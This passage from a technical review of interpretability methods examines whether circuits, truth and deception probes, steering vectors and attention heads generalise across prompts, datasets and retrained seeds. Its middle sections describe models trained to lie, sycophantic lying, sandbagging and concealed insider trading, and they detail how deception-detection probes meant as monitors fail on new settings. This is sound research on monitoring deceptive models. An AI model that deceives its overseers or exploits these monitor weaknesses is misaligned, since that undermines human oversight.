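The single-prompt design doesn't always produce low overlap either. Wu and colleagues also applied it to small models trained on computer code, using different code snippets as templates. The tasks were to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark and to predict what follows "else" or "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the model's edges. The mean overlap between templates ranged from 0.21 to 0.45 depending on the model and task, so two circuits shared roughly 35% to 62% of their edges. Random circuits of that size would score about 0.03.

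Differences in design therefore explain a good part of the disagreement, but how much will be unclear until someone varies them separately. That experiment would use one model and one task, with mild and structural rewordings of the same prompts. For each template, the researcher would average the scores over many prompts, measure the split-half ceiling, and test the circuit on every other template. For now, the evidence supports only the claim that circuits often survive a reworded instruction but may not survive a new sentence structure.

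### Looking for a core that all phrasings share

If the circuits for different templates share some edges, a researcher might keep only those edges and claim that they are the mechanism. Feldhus and colleagues did this across answer formats, taking the edges that appear in both the rating circuit and the yes-or-no circuit for the same items and calling them the Latent Evaluator. In their account, this shared part computes the judgement, and separate late components turn it into a number or a word.

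The shared components might also be ones the model needs for any task. To test this, the researchers set the outputs of these components to zero, and the models lost their ability to judge. In four of the five models, factual knowledge also suffered, though mostly less than when the researchers switched off an equal number of random components. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48%, compared with about 20% after random ablation. The shared components matter more for judging than a random set would, but they are not used only for judging.

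The coding experiments raise the same doubt. Wu and colleagues tested whether models with most of their weights forced to zero would use a single circuit for all of a task's templates. As they allowed fewer non-zero weights, the overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on the quotation task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the other. But the overlap between circuits for the two tasks rose by a similar amount, so the sparser models may just have been reusing the same few components for everything. On the quotation task, all the sparse models also had less overlap between templates than the two ordinary models, which scored 0.37 and 0.38.

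A claim about a shared core needs three checks. First, the researcher should find the core on some templates and measure how much of the behaviour it preserves on held-out ones, because the edges common to every circuit may be too few to produce the behaviour. Second, they should remove any edges that also appear in circuits for an unrelated task with the same kind of answer. Third, they should compare the core with an equally large set of edges from a single template's circuit. If the core transfers no better than that set, there is no reason to single it out.

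### Defining a task by its circuit

Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that if each template may use a different circuit, no search will ever find the complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. They suggest instead defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Under this definition, subject–verb agreement may not be a single task for GPT-2 small, even though linguists find the category useful.

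The pessimistic half of this argument goes too far, because an unlimited number of templates doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. In their own clearest example, the templates fell into just two groups, and a researcher could describe two circuits and say when the model uses each. The practical difficulty is that an untested template might belong to a third group. Wu and colleagues sensibly suggest that the more alike the circuits from different templates are, the more confident a researcher can be that changing the circuit will work elsewhere.

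A worse problem with the proposed definition is that it can make a claim about generalisation impossible to refute. Suppose a researcher claims that a circuit explains how a model performs a task, and someone finds a template on which the explanation fails. If the task is defined as whatever engages the circuit, the researcher can reply that the new template was never part of the task. The claim is then true by definition and gives no prediction for new prompts.

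It is also unclear what counts as the same circuit. Three templates might each have a circuit of eight edges, with A and B sharing six edges, B and C sharing six, and A and C sharing four. The Jaccard indices for these pairs are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.5, A and B count as the same task, and so do B and C, but A and C do not. A different cut-off, search method or circuit size could change these groupings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no principled way to decide which templates belong together.

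The idea becomes useful if the researcher treats the groups as a hypothesis. They can find the groups on one set of templates, then write a rule that assigns a new template to a group from its text alone. For the agreement task, the rule might be whether the noun that governs the verb is the last word of the prompt. They then use the rule to predict the group of each held-out template before searching for its circuit, and check whether the circuit matches the prediction. The claim fails if the circuits don't match. If they do, others can use the rule to tell which sentences the circuit covers without rerunning the search on every new prompt.

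## Changing the topic and the setting: probes and steering vectors

Rewording an IOI prompt does not change the task, but probes and steering vectors usually must work across larger changes in topic and setting. For example, a team that trains a lie-detection probe on false statements about geography will want it to catch a model that conceals insider trading. Such a probe can score almost perfectly on held-out examples from its own dataset, yet do no better than guessing on another, or even rank honest examples as more deceptive than dishonest ones.

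### Labels that coincide in the training data

A probe can't learn to tell two properties apart if they never varied separately in its training data. Held-out examples from the same dataset won't reveal the problem, because the two properties coincide there too.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The secret bit and the answer the prompt asks for therefore always match on ally trials and always differ on rival trials.

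Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose the model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 1 if the secret bit is 1, and otherwise 0. The second is 2 if the required answer is 1, and otherwise 0. A researcher trains a probe for the secret bit on ally trials only. Standard training favours small weights, so it puts more weight on the larger signal and arrives at weights in the ratio 1 to 2:

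score = 1 × first number + 2 × second number

| Trial | Secret bit | Required answer | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |

As a detector of the truth, the probe has an AUROC of 1 on ally trials and 0 on rival trials, where it gives higher scores when the secret bit is 0. If the model had encoded the secret bit more strongly than the required answer, the same procedure would have produced a probe with an AUROC of 1 on both. We can't tell from the ally trials alone which case applies.

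Jayabahu found something similar in a real model, using rewards to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the model's last layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still easy to read. Someone who saw only the first result and took those probes for truth detectors might have concluded that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth.

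The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probes may have only read a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying.

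Coinciding labels don't always lead to a reversal. Two other models gave rivals the same answer regardless of the secret bit, and the ally-trained probes for these models scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials.

### What an AUROC far below 0.5 means

Swapping the two labels while keeping a probe's scores changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. Jayabahu's ally-trained probes scored 0.006 as detectors of the secret bit, so they scored 0.994 as detectors of the required answer. An AUROC of 0.28 becomes 0.72. A probe that picked up nothing relevant would score close to 0.5, so a score far below 0.5 shows that the probe is tracking something related to the label, but in the reverse direction.

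Small test sets can also produce low scores by chance. With 20 examples of each class, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.09, so a score of 0.35 is not surprising. With 200 of each, the standard error is about 0.03.

Reversing the probe's output does not solve the problem. The researcher needs labelled examples from the new setting to know that the output needs reversing, and the reversed probe fails in the original setting. In the example above, it would get every ally trial wrong.

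### Filling in a transfer matrix

To test whether a probe generalises, the researcher holds out whole topics and datasets, just as they hold out whole templates when they test a circuit on new wording. The result is a table called a transfer matrix:

1. Gather several datasets that differ in topic or setting. For each one, write down what the label means and which other properties always coincide with it, such as a particular system prompt.
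2. Choose the layer, the type of probe and its settings using only the training dataset.
3. Train a probe on each dataset, freeze it, and test it on every other dataset. Each row of the matrix is a training set and each column a test set. For the diagonal, use held-out examples from the training dataset.
4. Train a probe on all the datasets but one and test it on the one left out. Repeat for each dataset.
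5. Run the same tests with classifiers that see only the length of the text, its word counts or its style. If one of them transfers as well as the probe, the datasets may share a superficial cue.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, filled in such a matrix for four sizes of Gemma 3. One dataset contained factual questions with system prompts that asked for true or false answers. Another contained role-play that called for deception, and the third contained statements that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters:

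| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each of the three probes detects deception perfectly on its own dataset (the diagonal), but none works reliably on the others. Transfer can also be better in one direction than the other. The role-play probe does fairly well on instructed lies, but the instructed-lies probe does slightly worse than guessing on role-play. Kumar also tested whether the probes failed because each dataset has a different best layer, and concluded that the layer mattered little. However, the averages reported for that test don't match the matrix. The starting average for this model is 0.60, while the six off-diagonal cells above average 0.42.

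A classifier based on word frequencies scored between about 0.48 and 0.56 on instructed lies, depending on the model. The probes were therefore detecting something that word frequencies don't capture, but it may not have been deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes identified these examples as reliably as the actual lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both in the two models that Kumar checked. The instruction to lie coincided with the label throughout the dataset, and the probes had apparently learned to detect the instruction.

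AUROC also measures only the ranking within each test set, so it can miss a threshold that fails on a new topic. Suppose true statements score 5 to 6 and false ones 1 to 2 on one topic, while true statements score 9 to 10 and false ones 6 to 7 on another. The AUROC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 3.5 chosen on the first topic would label every statement on the second one true. Anyone who plans to use a probe as a monitor should therefore also report its error rates at a fixed threshold.

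### Frozen and refitted probes

Training a new probe for each condition can create differences that don't exist in the model. Jayabahu ran the game on Llama-3.1-8B with 15 system prompts and trained a probe on ally trials from one of them. On the other 14, Jayabahu compared this frozen probe with one refitted to each prompt's own ally trials. On rival trials, AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the refitted probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the frozen probe.

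For one prompt, the refitted and frozen probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. A researcher who had used only the refitted probe would probably have concluded that this prompt reversed the model's representation of the truth, even though the original direction, which the frozen probe used, still worked.

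Researchers should report results for both frozen and refitted probes, because a frozen probe tests whether the old direction still works and a refitted probe tests whether any direction does. When Jayabahu took probes from the game in which the prompt states the secret bit and applied them to the version in which the model has to infer it, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model. Refitted probes reached 1.000 in the same model on that version.

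### Truth across several domains

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes had AUROCs above 0.95 within each kind and transferred well to the other kinds. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The researchers chose the layer and probe type partly by how well probes transferred among these kinds, so the transfer scores are probably slightly too high.

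They also built two harder tests. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user and that user's answer. An example counted as a lie if the model dropped its first answer to agree with the user. In the honest examples, the user's answer matched the model's own. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so agreement alone couldn't distinguish lies from honest answers.

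In the other test, the researchers used a prompt instructing the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and followed it with true or false statements. Because this prompt calls for falsehoods, they counted the true statements as dishonest. They call this expectation-inverted lying.

Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on these tests. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, partly because statements in its training data were labelled honest exactly when they were false. A probe that had learned only about literal truth would have scored close to 0 on ordinary statements, while one that had learned only whether a statement fits the prompt would have scored close to 1. The probe had probably learned a mixture, with more weight on literal truth.

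Ying and colleagues also trained a single probe on all the domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain, so one direction can classify all of them. This doesn't show that the probe would work on a new kind of lie, because every domain was in the training data. The joint probe also can't be a detector of literal truth, since one of its training sets labels true statements as dishonest.

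The researchers then compared chat models with their base versions, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. Probes trained on the factual kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying better in the base models than in the chat models.

| Model | AUROC on sycophantic lying, base | AUROC on sycophantic lying, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.62 |
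| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Ying and colleagues suggest that training as an assistant moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods in the model's representations, which might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison doesn't show that one causes the other. In two Qwen models, the gap appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights much more strongly, so it depends partly on how they train the probe. Even the base-model scores are too low for a usable detector.

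### Broader training data

These failures may have occurred because the training data were too narrow. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. This transfer result is better evidence than joint training alone because it includes tasks outside the probes' training data.

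Kumar tested the idea on style. The researcher asked the Gemma models to answer like a pirate, a robot or a sarcastic speaker, among other styles, and found that a probe trained on plain answers dropped to chance in the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar then added four styles to the training data and tested on the other four:

| Layer | Training data | Mean AUROC on the four held-out styles |
|---|---|---|
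| 27 | Plain answers | 0.485 |
| 34 | Plain answers | 0.921 |
| 34 | Plain answers and four other styles | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the collapse was entirely an artefact of narrow training data, but the middle row shows that most of the recovery came before Kumar added any styles. Kumar attributes this early recovery to the new layer. However, the 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar jump, from 0.78 to 0.92, so something else may also have changed. The extra styles removed most of the remaining error.

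This experiment tested new styles for the same instructed lies, so it doesn't show whether varied styles would fix the failures in the transfer matrix. The system prompt still coincided with the label, and Kumar accepts that the improved probe may just be a more robust detector of the instruction to lie.

### Restricting the probe to selected directions

Another approach limits which directions a probe can use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-play and tested them on other datasets. They kept the first 100 principal components of the training activations, which are the directions along which those activations vary most, and looked for a subset on which a probe would transfer better.

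| Test dataset | All activations | Components chosen with labels from the test dataset | Components chosen by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that conceal insider trading | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 |

The middle column gives an upper limit, because the researchers used labelled examples from the test dataset to choose about 15 components, though they still trained the probe's weights on role-play. The training activations therefore contained good directions, but the ordinary probe put too much weight on others.

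For the last column, they used no data from the test datasets. They showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging. On a third dataset, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. All of these results come from one model and one training dataset.

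Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose directions without a labelled deception dataset. They had a model play honest characters, such as a whistleblower, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor, and answer the same questions in each role. They averaged the activations for each character, took the main directions along which the characters differed, and trained probes on only those directions. They built directions for sycophancy in a similar way.

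Across ten datasets, transfer improved for most pairs of datasets, mainly those where ordinary probes had transferred badly, but it fell for some pairs that already worked. The sycophancy datasets formed two clusters, with good transfer within each and poor transfer between them. The sycophancy test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each, so the result for any single pair is very noisy, but a gain across many pairs is more convincing.

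### Do the topics share one representation?

A probe may fail to transfer to a new topic even if the model does not represent truth separately for each topic. Ying and colleagues argue that the probe may have missed a shared direction because another direction worked equally well on its training data. Yoo and Skapars's results support this, since choosing better components greatly improved transfer from the same training examples.

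Successful joint training is also weak evidence for a shared representation. Suppose a model encodes truth about geography along one axis and truth about ethics along another, unrelated axis. The sum of the two axes is a single direction that classifies both topics. A probe trained on both would learn this direction and score perfectly, but it would be useless on a third topic that the model encodes along a third unrelated axis. Leaving each topic out of training in turn, then testing the probe on it, would detect this problem.

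Ying and colleagues argue that directions of different generality coexist. They found several directions that worked on every domain, removed them from the activations, and trained new probes on what was left. Some of these probes performed well on their own domain and close to chance on the others, which is good evidence that some information about truth is domain-specific. The researchers concede that the general directions might just be combinations of specific ones, as in the geography and ethics example.

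Kumar claims to have rejected the idea that deception has a single direction, but part of the evidence doesn't support this. Probes limited to the first principal component scored only 0.61 to 0.80, while those with five or more components scored above 0.90. However many components it uses, a linear probe scores examples along a single direction, and Kumar's ordinary probes scored at least 0.998. The result shows only that the direction with the most variation is a poor choice. The failed transfers are more relevant, but they are open to Ying and colleagues' objection.

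Comparing the angles between probes can be misleading too. Say that activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and that two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But they rank examples almost identically, because the activations hardly vary along the second axis. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the test activations vary along it:

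similarity = wₐᵀΣwᵦ / √(wₐᵀΣwₐ × wᵦᵀΣwᵦ)

Here wₐ and wᵦ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. In the example, the similarity is 0.998. In the researchers' experiments, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Computing the measure requires a probe trained on the new topic, and a researcher with enough labels to train one can measure the transfer directly.

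A direction that classifies well may also have little effect on behaviour, so steering vectors need their own generalisation tests. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the directions they had found and measured its preference for correct over incorrect answers to factual questions. Most domain-specific directions increased this preference slightly, while the general one reduced it. In Jayabahu's game, the mixed probe detected the truth better than the ally-trained one but was less effective for steering one of the models.

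### Steering vectors in a new setting

Most of the evidence on steering concerns contrastive activation addition. In this method, the researcher appends two answers to each question, one that shows the desired behaviour and one that doesn't, and records the activations for both. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector, which the researcher can apply at different strengths.

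Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of steering vectors in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. They applied each vector at seven strengths and measured how steeply the logit difference between the desired and undesired answers rose with strength, a slope they called steerability. On several datasets, steering moved the model away from the desired behaviour for nearly half of the inputs.

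Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets, steering worked better when the desired answer was option A, and on others when it was option B. This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the options in the training data. Anyone who repeats the test should report results separately for each answer format.

Tan and colleagues then took vectors from plain prompts and applied them when the system prompt or the user encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The rank correlation between steerability in the original and new settings was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. This is encouraging, but a rank correlation measures only whether the datasets stay in the same order. It would still have been 1 if every vector had lost half its effect, and steering was in fact weaker on average in the new settings. The questions also came from the same datasets, so the experiment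 changed the setting but not the topic.

Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that steerability depends largely on the dataset. Vectors tended to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. This correlation was weak, but it is a concern for anyone who wants to steer a model towards behaviour it does not normally show.

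### Predicting when steering will be reliable

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tests whether better training prompts make steering more reliable, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. The seven types of training prompt varied in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The test prompts always had the same format.

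All seven types had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But steering moved the model away from the desired answer for about a third of the samples, which an average can easily hide. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. A vector with no systematic effect would produce a share of 50%, the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.5.

The vectors from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling noise can't explain this, because vectors computed from different samples of the same prompt type had similarities above 0.99 when each sample had 200 or more examples. Braun (2025) finds in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a longer account of this work, that about 150 examples are enough for a stable vector on most datasets. The finding that the vectors steer about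 equally well therefore generalises across prompt types, but a claim that the model has one particular direction for a behaviour does not.

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a steering vector will work. One is how closely the differences for individual examples agree with their average. Suppose two examples have differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it. Differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Both pairs give the same steering vector, but it describes only the second pair well.

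The other property is how well the vector separates activations for the desired and undesired answers. The researchers projected both groups onto the steering direction and calculated

d′ = |difference between the two means| / √(average of the two variances)

Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer samples that steering shifted in the wrong direction. Researchers can calculate both measures before steering and drop vectors with low values. The evidence comes from one model released in 2023 and multiple-choice questions, so it may not carry over to newer models or longer answers.

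Both measures also describe the dataset that produced the vector, and a vector can do well on that dataset but fail on another topic. To test for this, researchers can build a transfer matrix for steering. Each cell is the effect of one dataset's vector on a second dataset, divided by the effect of the second dataset's own vector there. Tan and colleagues used this ratio, which they called relative steerability, to compare prompt settings. They excluded cases where a setting's own vector had little effect, to avoid dividing by a small number.

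## Retraining the model or the sparse autoencoder from another seed

In all the tests so far, the researcher changed the inputs or the analysis but kept the same trained network. That network is partly a product of chance, because the same training recipe with a new random seed gives a different one. A finding that uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also depends on the SAE's own seed.

A researcher can retrain either network, and people often confuse the two tests:

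| What the researcher retrains | What stays the same | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| The language model | Architecture, size, training text, method of analysis | Whether the training recipe reliably produces the mechanism |
| The SAE | The language model and its activations | Whether the feature depends on one run of the SAE |

If someone retrains only the SAE and a feature disappears, the change comes from the SAE, because the model's activations are the same. If they retrain both the model and the SAE, either could be the cause. It is therefore best to train at least two SAEs on the original model first. The agreement between them gives a ceiling for comparisons between models, much as the split-half ceiling does for circuits.

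### Matching heads between two networks

Head numbers are arbitrary, so a researcher has to find out which head in one network corresponds to which head in another. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this with attention patterns. For each prompt, a head's attention weights form a table with one row and one column per token. Both networks read the same tokens, so their tables are directly comparable. The procedure has four steps:

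1. Choose one network as the anchor and one of its heads. For each prompt, calculate the cosine similarity between that head's table and the table of every head in the same layer of a second network.
2. Average each similarity over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which belongs to the head's best match in the second network.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 with every other retrained network, and average the best matches. The result is the head's stability.

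Two anchor heads can have the same best match. Suppose a layer has two heads, with these similarities:

| | Head 1 in the second network | Head 2 in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor head 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Anchor head 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both anchor heads match head 1, with an average score of 0.85. If each head can be used only once, the best pairing averages 0.65. The first average measures how well each anchor head is matched by any head in the layer, while the second measures how closely the two layers contain the same set of heads. The Hungarian algorithm is a standard way to find the best one-to-one pairing when there are too many heads or features to try every option.

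Prompt length also affects the score. Suppose one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token. The first token can only attend to itself, and from the second token both heads attend to the first. Their tables therefore match in the first two rows and differ in the rest, so on a prompt of n tokens their cosine similarity is 2/n, or 0.40 for five tokens and 0.04 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and this effect probably explains some of the fall.

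### Undoing a rotation

Directions in the residual stream need a different treatment, because two retrained networks may store the same information in different directions. If everything that a network's components write into the residual stream were rotated, and everything they read from it were adjusted to match, the network's outputs would stay the same, apart from some complications in the steps that rescale activations between layers. Training does little to favour one rotation over another.

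Here are invented activations for three tokens:

| Token | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

For every token, the activation vectors from networks A and B are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0, but a 90-degree rotation converts one network's activations exactly into the other's. A probe or steering vector from network A would fail in network B unless the researcher rotated it first.

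The usual method for finding the rotation is orthogonal Procrustes alignment:

1. Run the same text through both networks. Store network B's activations at one layer in a matrix X and network A's in a matrix Y, with one row per token.
2. Subtract each column's average.
3. Calculate XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ.
4. Set R = UVᵀ. Of all rotations and reflections, this one brings XR closest to Y.
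5. Apply R to activations from new text and measure how well they match.

The last step matters because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, and could fit the original text better than it fits other text. As a control, the researcher can shuffle the rows of Y before fitting R. If the match on new text is just as good as without shuffling, the alignment gives no information about how the two networks represent particular tokens.

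### Available sets of retrained models

Few researchers can afford to train many language models, so most tests use public sets of models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) releases one such set, an extension of Pythia, and compares earlier sets.

| Set | Networks | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Nine new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, plus the original runs | 154 per run |
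| Retrained GPT-2 models | Ten runs across two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters | 600 per run |
| MultiBERTs | 25 runs of BERT, an older model that does not generate text from left to right | The final one for each run, and 28 earlier ones for five runs |
| Bali and colleagues | 1,210 networks of 26 designs, from 7 to 124 million parameters | Weights of every network |

Another group trained ten copies of Llama-2-7B from different seeds but did not release them. Public evidence about seeds therefore comes almost entirely from models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

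In PolyPythias, the seed determines both the initial weights and which documents are in the same batch, so a difference between models trained from two seeds could come from either. To find out which, a researcher would have to train new models that share the initial weights but not the batches, or the batches but not the initial weights.

Retrained models can also differ in behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice science questions and found only moderate agreement between seeds (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5). They identified two runs of the 410-million-parameter model as outliers, both of which had sudden jumps in training loss. Researchers should check that each retrained model can do the task before looking for a mechanism, and should report results with and without outliers.

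### Which attention heads recur

Bali and colleagues measured the stability of attention heads in 26 GPT-style model designs with 2, 4, 8 or 12 layers. They trained 50 copies of each design with up to eight layers and five copies of each of the two 12-layer designs, which are the size of GPT-2 small. They compared the heads on 100 prompts.

The least stable heads were in the middle layers. In one design with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer designs, the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way through the network, and deeper designs had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still matched a head at the same depth, although those in the middle layers often matched one in a neighbouring layer.

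This pattern may partly reflect similarity among the heads within each layer. If all eight heads in a layer attend to nearly the same tokens, every head will have an excellent match in a retrained network, even if none has a specialised role that recurs. Bali and colleagues also compared heads within a single network and found that early and late layers had the most similar heads, while middle layers had the most distinctive ones. A score of 0.70 for a distinctive head might therefore be better evidence of a recurring mechanism than a score of 1.0 for a generic one. Reporting how far each head's best match exceeds its average similarity to the other candidates would help separate these cases.

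The choice of optimiser, the rule that updates the weights during training, also affected how stable the heads were. The 26 designs form 13 pairs that differ only in whether they were trained with Adam or with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without feed-forward networks, but helped little in the shallow models that had them. The models predicted text about equally well with either optimiser, so two teams could train equally good models on the same text, yet one team's heads would be much easier to find again after retraining.

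Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause the instability. They noticed that layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with at least four layers, but ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. (With two layers it is always 1 or −1, because a line fits any two points.) The AdamW experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers changed the training themselves, but it doesn't single out query weights because weight decay affects the other weights too.

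They also switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the network became at predicting text. In deeper layers, less stable heads tended to matter more, but the correlations were small and noisy, and each came from only 8 to 16 heads in a single network. With eight heads, a correlation between two unrelated measures has a standard error of nearly 0.4. If the pattern is real, it would be a problem for interpretability, because the most important heads would be the hardest to find again.

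Bali and colleagues report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs with similar activations in one network also have similar activations in the other. Rotations don't affect CKA, which is appropriate here, but its scale differs from that of the cosine similarity between attention tables, so a CKA score of 0.9 and a cosine of 0.8 don't show that the residual stream is more stable. A fair comparison would use one measure for both, such as CKA on the heads' outputs.

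### When and where a head appears

Instead of matching every head, a researcher can look for one kind of head in each network. Trott did this for heads that attend to the previous token, using nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes. He ran sentences from ten English stories through every network at 16 points in training. For each head, he averaged the attention weight from every token to the one before it:

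score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j.

In nearly every network, the score of the highest-scoring head followed the same course. It began to rise between steps 512 and 2,000, after about 1 to 4 billion tokens of training. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 networks. The timing was most similar among seeds of the same size, but the average correlation between sizes was still 0.95. In larger models, the score began to rise slightly earlier and rose more steeply.

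These correlations are weaker evidence than the common starting point, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will be highly correlated. Larger models may have reached higher peaks partly because they have more heads. Pythia-14M has 24 heads and Pythia-410M has 384, and the highest of 384 scores will usually exceed the highest of 24 even if the heads are otherwise alike.

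The location of these heads was less regular. They were in either layer 3 or layer 4 across the seeds of Pythia-14M, and their location varied even more between model sizes. A claim based on one of those seeds that the model attends to the previous token in layer 3 would be wrong for many of the others.

*Start Making Sense(s)* reports a similar result for ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". The researchers measured how much attention heads attended from the ambiguous noun to the word that settles its meaning, and how well the distance between a word's representations in two sentences predicted people's judgements of how related its meanings were. In all nine seeds of Pythia-14M, both measures changed sharply at similar points in training, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended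 most to the informative word was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

This is weaker independent confirmation than it appears. In the sentences used to test the nine seeds, the informative word always came immediately before the noun, so a head that attends to the previous token would pass the test even if it were insensitive to meaning. Both studies may have found some of the same heads. The paper also describes the nine models as trained on identical batches in the same order, but van der Wal and colleagues, who trained them, report that the batches differed. The variation in layers might therefore come from the initial weights, the data order or both.

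### Why similar attention does not prove similar function

The researchers' further tests on the main release of Pythia-14M show that attention can be misleading. On the original sentences, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the informative word, so both looked like heads for resolving ambiguity. The researchers then separated the informative word from the noun, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One head still attended to "friendly", but the other now attended mostly to "of", the word next to the noun.

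Even heads that pass such a test can have very different effects. When the researchers disabled the two layer-3 heads, the model's representations matched human judgements clearly less well than when they disabled two other layer-3 heads. In Pythia-410M, disabling six heads whose attention was more robust to changes in the sentences had a tiny effect, and in the final layers the effect was no different from that of disabling comparison heads. The larger model may have many heads that can do the same job.

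The paper reports these causal tests only for the main models, not the nine retrained copies. Trott likewise measured only attention, so neither study shows that the heads in models trained from different seeds do the same thing. A researcher could test that by using attention to pick candidate heads in each model, disabling each head or patching its output, and comparing the effects.

### Retraining the SAE on an unchanged model

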